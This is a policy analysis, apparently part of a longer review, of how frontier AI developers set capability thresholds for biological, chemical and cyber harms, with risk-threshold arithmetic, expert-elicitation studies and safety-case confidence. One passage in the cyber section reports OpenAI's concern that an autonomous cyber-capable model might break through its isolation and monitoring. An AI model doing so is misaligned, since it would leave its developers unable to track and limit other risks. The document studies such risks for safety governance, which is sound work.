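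### Three thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

All three companies set a threshold for helping relatively unsophisticated people to carry out an attack.

| | OpenAI ("High") | Anthropic ("non-novel" weapons) | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Attackers with low to medium resources |
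| What the help leads to | They can create known biological or chemical threats | They make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and use them | Additional expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the threshold | No generative AI |

OpenAI's threshold requires only that the attacker create the threat, whereas Anthropic's also requires the attacker to use it. A system that could guide a novice through production but not through release would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Anthropic's. OpenAI's tests do include release, however, as the last of five stages that begin with forming the idea and acquiring materials. DeepMind describes attackers by their resources rather than their training, so its threshold covers a well-educated person with little money, who may be too skilled to count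 as a novice under OpenAI's.

OpenAI also treats chemical and biological weapons as one category. It prioritizes the biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is safe only if a model that fails the biological tests would also be too weak to help with chemical weapons. Chemical attacks may be easier for some attackers, in which case a low biological score would give false reassurance. The shortcut of testing only the easiest threat models has the same problem.

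The developers differ more on higher thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to tools and equipment. Google DeepMind has no higher level for these weapons. In April 2026 it added a lower one, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

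Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold in May 2026. The threshold in version 3.1 covered systems that could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers systems that can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to new weapons. The test case is a well-funded team that could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The harm now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

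Anthropic (2026) says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is easier to test because evaluators can compare the model's work with a specialist's, whereas the earlier phrase, "significantly help", gave them no point of comparison. But the new wording depends on the claim that expertise is the main barrier. If the main barrier were equipment or production, a model could remove it without reaching the threshold.

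### Cyber, and why one company has no threshold for it

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The threshold covers attackers who launch many more attacks of the same quality, whom Goemans and colleagues' definition of uplift leaves out. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

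Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no entry for cyber. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had never made cyber a formal category and had listed it only as a capability under "active assessment".

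Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still leaves out cyberattacks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them.

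That argument has some force if "catastrophic" means a threat to human existence. It is weaker if a cyberattack can make other catastrophes more likely. OpenAI gives this as a reason for tracking cyber capability. It says a cyber-capable model that can also act for long periods without direction might break through its isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers part of the same risk.

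The omission of cyberattacks is also awkward because Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, which solved most of the UK institute's expert-level cyber tasks. A developer that relied on Anthropic's list for an inability argument could show that a model was below every threshold without addressing cyberattacks. Anthropic says, however, that the policy covers only its highest-priority risks and that the company deals with other harms and legal duties elsewhere.

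### Describing a skill or describing a harm

OpenAI's biological and cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model can do or help someone do. DeepMind's describe an outcome, namely additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's combine the two by naming a kind of help or a skill and requiring that the resulting weapon have catastrophic potential.

OpenAI's threshold describes a skill, so it is easier to test than DeepMind's, which describes additional severe harm. Evaluators can give a model a well-defended practice network and see whether it breaks in. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its wording why this level of skill is too much. DeepMind's threshold doesn't need that explanation, since severe harm is clearly unacceptable. However, test scores can't show whether a model would cause the harm, because that also depends on attackers and defenders.

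Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Its published misuse thresholds don't list those capabilities. In a 2025 post, the company says it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Wording the thresholds in terms of harm helps exclude impressive but harmless skills, but it gives outsiders less to check.

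DeepMind makes an inability argument when it treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. But if the threshold is itself an amount of harm, the argument nearly reduces to the claim that a model is safe because it would not cause severe harm. The argument then depends mainly on how DeepMind judges whether a model is near the threshold. For this it uses "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information.

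### Harms that fit no list of capabilities

These lists would omit some harms even if every capability on them were easy to test. A system that gives wrong medical advice does harm because it is not capable enough, so proving that it lacks dangerous skills does not show that it is safe. Other harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read, may come from millions of ordinary uses that are not dangerous individually.

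The developers respond that their frameworks are deliberately narrow. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive enough attention, and deals with lesser harms through its other safety work. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider responsibility practices. This division is fair as long as nobody presents a framework's results as showing that a model is safe in general.

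Anthropic's table lists "capability or usage" thresholds, and one of them, for misaligned systems, depends partly on usage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its owner gave it more access. Testing the model alone would not detect this, so the developer has to track how people use the model.

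### What outside reviewers make of the reasons

Outside reviewers have welcomed some recent changes but question how far anyone can check the companies' choices. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the April 2026 version an improvement overall and highlights its new lower-level thresholds, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to Anthropic's February rewrite but came to view it fairly positively, mainly because they value the new Risk Reports. They object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

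Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for an external reviewer to assess whether a Risk Report contains enough information and how strong its analysis is. This review could cover the criteria for choosing threat models. Anthropic must commission one only if either the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, asks for one. According to thezvi, the Trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report.

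## How is an acceptable level of risk turned into a capability threshold?

Koessler and colleagues propose working back from harm to capability. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills a given number of people. It then uses threat models to estimate how likely that harm would be at different levels of capability. It sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk, without added safeguards, would exceed the risk threshold.

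Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk threshold allows an AI system to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a large biological attack. Analysts estimate that a system that can summarise published research would add 0.001 points, and that one that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would add 0.05. The capability threshold should then lie between those two abilities.

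Companies already build threat models, but Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that they mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the system or society may have improved its defences.

### Arguments for and against starting from risk

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that these thresholds concern harm to society directly, so a company that uses them is less likely to restrict capabilities that turn out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also give different areas a common unit, such as deaths or dollars. Without one, a company might accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and never notice, although risk estimates would reveal this even if the company set no threshold. A company that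 has set a limit in advance has to act on its estimates, and it can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A regulator that limits risk can also let companies choose their own safety measures, so its rules go out of date less quickly.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A general-purpose system also has more effects than anyone can foresee, so a risk threshold has to specify which ones count. Koessler and colleagues think the case for including an effect is clearest when a single event causes large-scale harm and no other company that built on the system could be held responsible.

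Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. A regulator could check the estimates, or require a company to have different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. Finally, deciding how much risk is acceptable requires judgements about matters such as the value of a life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a system.

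Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are so unreliable. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but keep it because the capability has substantial benefits or there are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Risk thresholds can also directly affect a release. For instance, a company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

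This compromise is sensible, but it partly brings back the problem that risk thresholds were meant to solve, since a company can usually find a reason to doubt an inconvenient estimate. A safety case could help by recording both the estimate and the company's reasons for departing from it, so that a reviewer can object.

### What a limit of one in ten million would require

The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. This is not unusually strict. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

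No test score comes close to supporting such a claim. Suppose only one group in the world attempts a mass-casualty attack every ten years, and it would certainly fail without AI. To stay within the limit, the system must give that group less than a one in a million chance of success. If a model fails a practice attack ten times out of ten, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. To show by testing alone, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million failures in a row, and the result would still apply only to the practice attack.

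The limit also applies to all routes to harm combined. Splitting it equally among the 63 threat models in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues would allow each a yearly probability of about 1.6 in a billion and leave nothing for biological weapons.

A developer therefore has to support most of the claim with other evidence about how many people would attempt the attack, how often they would fail at steps the system can't help with, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Buhl and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration. They expect early safety cases to use broad objectives or capability thresholds, and later ones to increasingly use direct measures of risk as methods improve.

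### A formula for expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to connect test results to harm with a formula. They use expected harm, which is the average harm per year once each outcome is weighted by its probability. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and by the harm per success. They then subtract the same product without AI, add up the differences, and scale the total according to how the developer releases the model:

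ΔE = Σ (N × P × h − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

ΔEᵣ = sᵣ × ΔE

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N, P, h | Attempts per year, chance that an attempt succeeds, and average harm per success, for one type of attack when attackers have the AI model |
| N₀, P₀, h₀ | The same three quantities without the model |
| Σ | The sum over all types of attack |
| ΔE | Extra expected harm per year if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers (public access) |
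| r | The way the developer releases the model |
| sᵣ | Harm under release r as a multiple of harm under public access, which counts as 1 |
| ΔEᵣ | Extra expected harm per year under release r |

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack. For example, they attribute $80 billion to phishing and account theft, based on 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate, and average losses of $10,000 per successful attempt.

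They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. They assume that harm per success stays the same and that attacks that would have happened anyway succeed no more often, so only extra attempts add harm. Each term in the sum becomes q × N₀ × P × h₀, where q is the number of extra attempts as a share of N₀, and P is now the success rate of those extra attempts. For phishing, q is 20% and P is 12%, which gives 16 million more attempts, 1.92 million more successes and $19.2 billion of extra harm.

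For ransomware against large companies, q is 10%, which adds 5,000 attempts. The 60% success rate comes from "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in a later one, and the estimate uses the later result. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is $12 billion.

| Level of attacker | Types of attack | Harm without the model ($ billion a year) | Extra harm with public access ($ billion a year) |
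|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Phishing; common malware | 120 | 26.40 |
| 2 | Email fraud; ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | 150 | 18.00 |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws; attacks through suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
| 5 (highest) | Disruption of critical infrastructure; national-scale compromise | 30 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 500 | 67.90 |

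They compare this with a limit of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California law. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so to stay under the limit, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access.

### How much of the result is assumption?

The arithmetic in the tables is correct, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the inputs are guesses. Only the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate on "The Last Ones" come from outside sources. The researchers chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, and did not check them against incident records. The figures imply, for example, that attackers already disrupt critical infrastructure six times a year at an average cost of $3 billion.

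The 1.5% also depends heavily on the total cost of cybercrime. At $100 billion a year, the permitted exposure rises to 7.4%, and at $1 trillion it falls to 0.7%. The total behind the 1.5% includes spending on security as well as losses from attacks. It also dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI, so it does not really measure harm without AI.

The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies is also doubtful, because the simulated network had no active defenders. Elsewhere in the paper, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step of an attack and get only 8.4%, and they don't resolve the discrepancy.

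The total also depends on two other assumptions. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented 75% of the extra harm from the two lowest levels of attacker, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't help existing attacks. Applying the higher success rates for the first three levels to those attacks as well would raise the total to about $164 billion.

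A more basic problem is that the legal figure concerns $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat $1 billion only as a rough point of reference. But a limit on single incidents might allow a release that the yearly total rules out. Only the two types of attack at the highest level cost more than $1 billion per success on average, and by the paper's own figures the model would add one such success about every 380 years, although the figures for the highest level are guesses too.

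### Can the calculation produce a capability threshold?

To obtain a capability threshold, a developer would have to work backwards from the limit of $1 billion of extra harm to a test score. The cyber calculation has no solution, because every possible score gives harm far above that limit. The score affects only the two types of attack on large companies, which together add $3 billion for every ten percentage points of success on the exercise "The Last Ones". With public access, a model that never completed the exercise would still add $49.9 billion of harm, and one that always completed it would add $79.9 billion.

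This happens because the calculation assigns every model the same increase in phishing, fraud and simple malware, regardless of its score. To fix this, researchers would need a test for each of those crimes and evidence of how the results affect attackers. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber trigger, but they justify it by the test results alone and say it would stand even if the harm figures changed.

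If one counts only the two types of attack that depend on the score, the method does translate $1 billion into a success rate of about 3%. Most current thresholds lack this kind of reason for choosing one score over another. But ten attempts are far too few to distinguish 3% from zero or from 10%, so the developer would also need to run many more attempts.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same structure but give no figure for harm. They multiply the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, so a model that makes planning much easier may add little risk if the physical work remains almost impossible. But attackers can complete some stages in several ways, and an analyst who considers only one will underestimate the risk. No validated test covers the whole sequence, and attempts are so rare that there is almost no baseline. Anterola and colleagues conclude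 that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical threshold. Expected harm is therefore harder to estimate for the rare catastrophes that most safety frameworks address than for frequent crimes with modest losses.

### Release conditions as part of the threshold

In this method, whether a level of capability is acceptable depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate the multiplier s separately for each level of attacker, as s = A × C × T × D + L. A is the share of attackers who get access, C is how much of the model's capability they can still use, T is how intensively they can use it, D is the chance that monitoring misses them, and L covers leaks such as theft of the model.

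| Release | s (depends on the attacker) | Extra harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | 135.8 |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

The multiplier for vetted customers is higher for more skilled attackers, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer much more easily than a petty criminal can. None of the multipliers has a source. If the multipliers for vetted customers are too low by slightly more than a factor of three, release to vetted customers also exceeds $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, and do not claim that any existing system of customer checks meets it.

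The value for internal use counts harm from people who misuse a model, including insiders and thieves. It leaves out harm that a model causes on its own initiative while its developer is using it, so a value near zero is not evidence that such harm is unlikely.

An inability argument can use only the first two rows of the table, because filters and customer checks are safeguards. If published weights double the harm, a developer who plans to publish them has to show that the extra harm under public access would be at most $0.5 billion. The capability threshold should then be lower than for a model that stays on the company's servers.

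Buhl and colleagues make a similar point without numbers. They want a safety case to describe the intended release and say which later changes, such as wider access, would require a new safety case. In their example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the safety case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. A capability threshold needs the same kind of condition, because justifying it for one form of release does not justify it for another.

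### Should the limit be a number at all?

Goemans and colleagues state their limit in words, arguing that linking test results to a number would suggest rigour that is "currently not within reach". They accept that a phrase such as "no unacceptable cyber risk" is open to wide interpretation, but consider it the most honest choice for now.

The cyber calculation gives this worry some support, because the extra harm is rounded to the nearest $10 million even though the starting figure is uncertain by a factor of ten. A reader who saw only the 1.5% could easily mistake it for a measurement.

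Nuclear engineers had a better basis for their numbers. For the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, published by the US nuclear regulator, analysts divided a reactor accident into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this method requires analysts to identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose AI system.

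The usual reply is that a threshold described in words depends on the same assumptions but doesn't state them. For example, a developer who lets a system raise non-experts to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, but no higher, has assumed something about how many people would use that help, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If those assumptions are wrong, the threshold is wrong too, and a reviewer can't correct them unless the developer states them.

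*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework on these grounds, scoring it 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, but it uses those numbers to sort capabilities into levels and never says what probability of such harm it would accept. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model just below the "High" threshold carries a yearly risk of one in a hundred or one in a million.

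*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that putting numbers on the parts of a threshold makes it testable and connects it to harm. It recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link events by the probability of each one given the others. Analysts can revise these probabilities when new test results or incidents come in. But the initial probabilities usually have to come from experts, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that getting well-calibrated estimates from experts is difficult.

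Goemans and colleagues object to connecting test scores to a numerical limit, and Koessler and colleagues don't want estimates alone to decide releases, but both positions leave room for using estimates to check a threshold stated in words. The cyber calculation is useful for this because it shows what the worded threshold alone would have hidden, namely that most of the estimated harm comes from common crimes that the chosen test doesn't measure, and that the case for vetted access depends on customer checks that nobody has audited.

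Reporting ranges instead of single figures would answer part of the objection about false rigour. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could then see whether the decision changes within the range. In the cyber example, the estimate for public access exceeds the $1 billion limit for every baseline cost of cybercrime from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the developer doesn't need the exact baseline, provided that a yearly total is the right thing to limit. The estimate for vetted customers reaches $0.63 billion at the top of the same range, which is close enough to the limit that the developer should get better evidence about the customer checks before deciding.

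## What can expert judgement contribute to setting a threshold?

Estimating harm requires numbers for things that haven't been measured, such as how often criminals would succeed with an AI system's help. A developer or regulator can get these numbers through expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear industry commonly uses this method where historical data are scarce.

### How a panel produces an estimate

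Many of these procedures descend from the Delphi method, first described in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer a question, see each other's answers without names, and answer again.

Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

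1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate.
2. The experts discuss each other's estimates and reasons.
3. Each expert gives a second, final estimate.
4. The organisers combine the final estimates.

Each estimate has four parts: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. For example, an expert might estimate that a criminal group with a certain AI model would break into a small company's network in 30% of attempts, with a plausible range of 15% to 60%, and be 80% confident that the true rate is in that range. Asking experts to choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it helps to reduce overconfidence.

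To combine the answers, the organisers fit a probability distribution to each expert's estimates for each input. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times. The experts don't have to agree. If half the panel thinks attacks succeed 5% of the time and the other half thinks 60%, the results form two clusters. A simple average would give about 33%, which nobody on the panel believes.

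Multiplying the best guesses would also be a mistake, because experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the fitted distribution. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost from $0.2 million to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million.

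### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues use IDEA within a six-step method for turning test results into estimates of harm:

1. Choose the threat models to study.
2. Split each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success, which together give the expected yearly harm.
3. Estimate these inputs for attackers without useful AI, from incident records, case studies and expert review.
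4. Choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for each input, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if attackers had a model able to solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for yearly harm.

In the fifth step, the organisers ask the experts questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI model could solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers produce a curve linking benchmark results to harm. A developer could then set the capability threshold at the hardest task for which the estimated harm stays within the limit. Anterola and colleagues say that a mature version of their cyber calculation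 would use IDEA estimates instead of the values they chose themselves.

The curve is only useful if the benchmark tasks resemble the attack. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks for all their cyber threat models. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, so the estimates for phishing rely on guesses about how well a model that is good at these tasks would deceive people.

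Breaking an attack into steps gives experts narrower questions, but small errors in their answers compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and experts estimate that AI raises the chance of success at each from 70% to 80%. The estimated chance of completing the attack then rises from 17% to 33%. If AI actually gave no help, an error of ten percentage points at each step would have led the experts to conclude that it roughly doubles the success rate. Murray and colleagues add that experts judging a narrow step may each imagine a different method of attack, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen.

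### Nine experts and one ransomware attack

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to apply the method, and nine accepted. These nine judged one scenario, in which attackers at the third of five skill levels break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steal and encrypt its data, and demand payment. The scenario had ten inputs with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. To save time, the organisers skipped inputs where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts worked separately over two rounds. Between the rounds, superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts, led an online workshop.

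The experts thought AI models available in late 2025 would increase expected yearly damage, and that a model able to solve every benchmark task would increase it further. The average estimate was above the middle half of the simulated results because a minority of very high values raised it. A regulator who limited average harm could therefore reach a different decision from one who looked at the median.

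The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is a problem for setting thresholds, because they usually lie above what current models can do, where the experts agree least.

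Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the other experts' disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have allowed for disagreement much more than others. These correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

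Two answers suggest that the estimates were difficult to make. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard.

### Language models in place of experts

Murray and colleagues found it too difficult to recruit enough people who understand both AI and cybercrime for the other eight scenarios, so they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all the model's uplift estimates for implausible values.

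In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and at most 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human panel's. The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps because the simulated experts were too similar. The model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although it had been told that the attacker's AI could do all the easier ones too.

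These weaknesses affect the main results. In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI increased the estimated harm. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, it appeared to reduce harm. The explanation generated by the simulated experts, that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, is possible. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the reduction to the model's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges and so lowered the average.

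A developer making an inability argument should be especially cautious about harm estimates from a language model simulating experts. If the model underestimates harm, the developer will set the threshold too high. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought simulated experts might replace or supplement scarce human experts, but wanted them to follow a structured process like the one people follow.

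### Asking about a catastrophe directly

Organisers can also ask experts how likely a catastrophe is and how their answer would change if AI had a particular capability. GovAI did this in a pilot survey for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which concerns programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. The researchers identified the main bottleneck as exploits that spread without user action, give an attacker extensive remote control, and work on widely used software.

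In one survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the ability to develop such exploits widely available. Under the same assumption, median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small and the respondents disagreed about safeguards, but the survey gives developers a specific capability to test and a reason to test it.

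The largest study of this kind for biological weapons is by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how it would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports these medians for the experts:

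| Assumption | Yearly probability of the epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on buyers of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The 1.25% figure is the relevant one for an inability argument about a model that could help half of non-experts make influenza, because the 0.4% figure assumes safeguards are in place.

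The estimate is slightly higher for a model that does well on a written test than for a world where half of non-experts can make a virus, which is strange. The difference is small and may be noise. Respondents may also have assumed that a model as good as the virologists would have many other abilities, in which case the increase to 1.5% measures more than the effect of virology skill.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests by the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. On the median expert's figures, the yearly risk would then be 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points above the baseline. That increase is 120,000 times the limit of one in ten million in the sample objective from Buhl and colleagues, although their limit is for a single system and the forecast covers AI in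 general. The experts might not accept the 1.5% today, because they could reasonably conclude from such an early pass that the test was easier, or less closely related to danger, than they had thought.

### Why biology is harder to judge than cybercrime

Cybercrime happens so often that analysts can estimate a baseline from past attacks, although the records are poor because companies often hide breaches and attackers rarely reveal their failures. Biological weapons have almost no such baseline, so experts have to judge events that have never happened.

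Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because fifty years without a certain kind of attack would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant yearly probability up to about 6%. A yearly probability of 0.3% means one event about every 330 years, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years, so a few decades of records are not enough to show which estimate is closer. Those records are also weak evidence about attackers who have new tools.

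Damage is also harder to estimate for biological weapons than for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk where rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. This problem affects part of the total for cybercrime, but extreme events are the main concern with biological weapons.

Researchers can still check some of the judgements behind a biological forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks used to reconstruct a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median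 was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%. This ordering may not hold in general, because the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. A developer therefore can't correct expert forecasts just by assuming that experts underestimate AI. AI would reach a threshold based on the written test sooner than the forecasters expected, but reaching it might add less risk than they thought.

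### How confident can a developer be in the whole argument?

Probabilities can also describe how likely a safety case's claims are to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold.

They combined the probabilities in two ways. One method multiplies them, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. With seven components, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the overall claim, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. With 90% confidence in each component, multiplication gives only 48% overall, and adding up the doubts gives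 30%.

Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in a judgement about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. The choice of threshold is one of the claims that would need this level of confidence, and the wide disagreement in the expert panels suggests that experts are unlikely to provide it. Independent arguments for the same claim could help, since the claim would still have support if one of them failed. Murray and colleagues believe that their method can still support claims about total risk with high confidence, because it carries the experts' uncertainty through the calculation. But this accounts only for uncertainty about the inputs, not for the possibility that the threat model is wrong or that an important one is missing.

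Even 95% confidence in a safety case would be too little for a strict risk threshold. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly probability of a disaster is below the threshold of one in ten million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If the real probability would be one in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall probability is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the threshold, and a developer who reports only the one in ten million leaves out most of the risk.

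Barrett and colleagues used language models as the panel that assigned the probabilities, so that outsiders could repeat the process. Repeating it would show whether the answers are stable, but stable answers can still be wrong. They found the search for doubts more useful than the final number. They recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the safety case, and that the developer prioritise these by how much each would reduce confidence, how likely it is to be real and how much work it would take to resolve.

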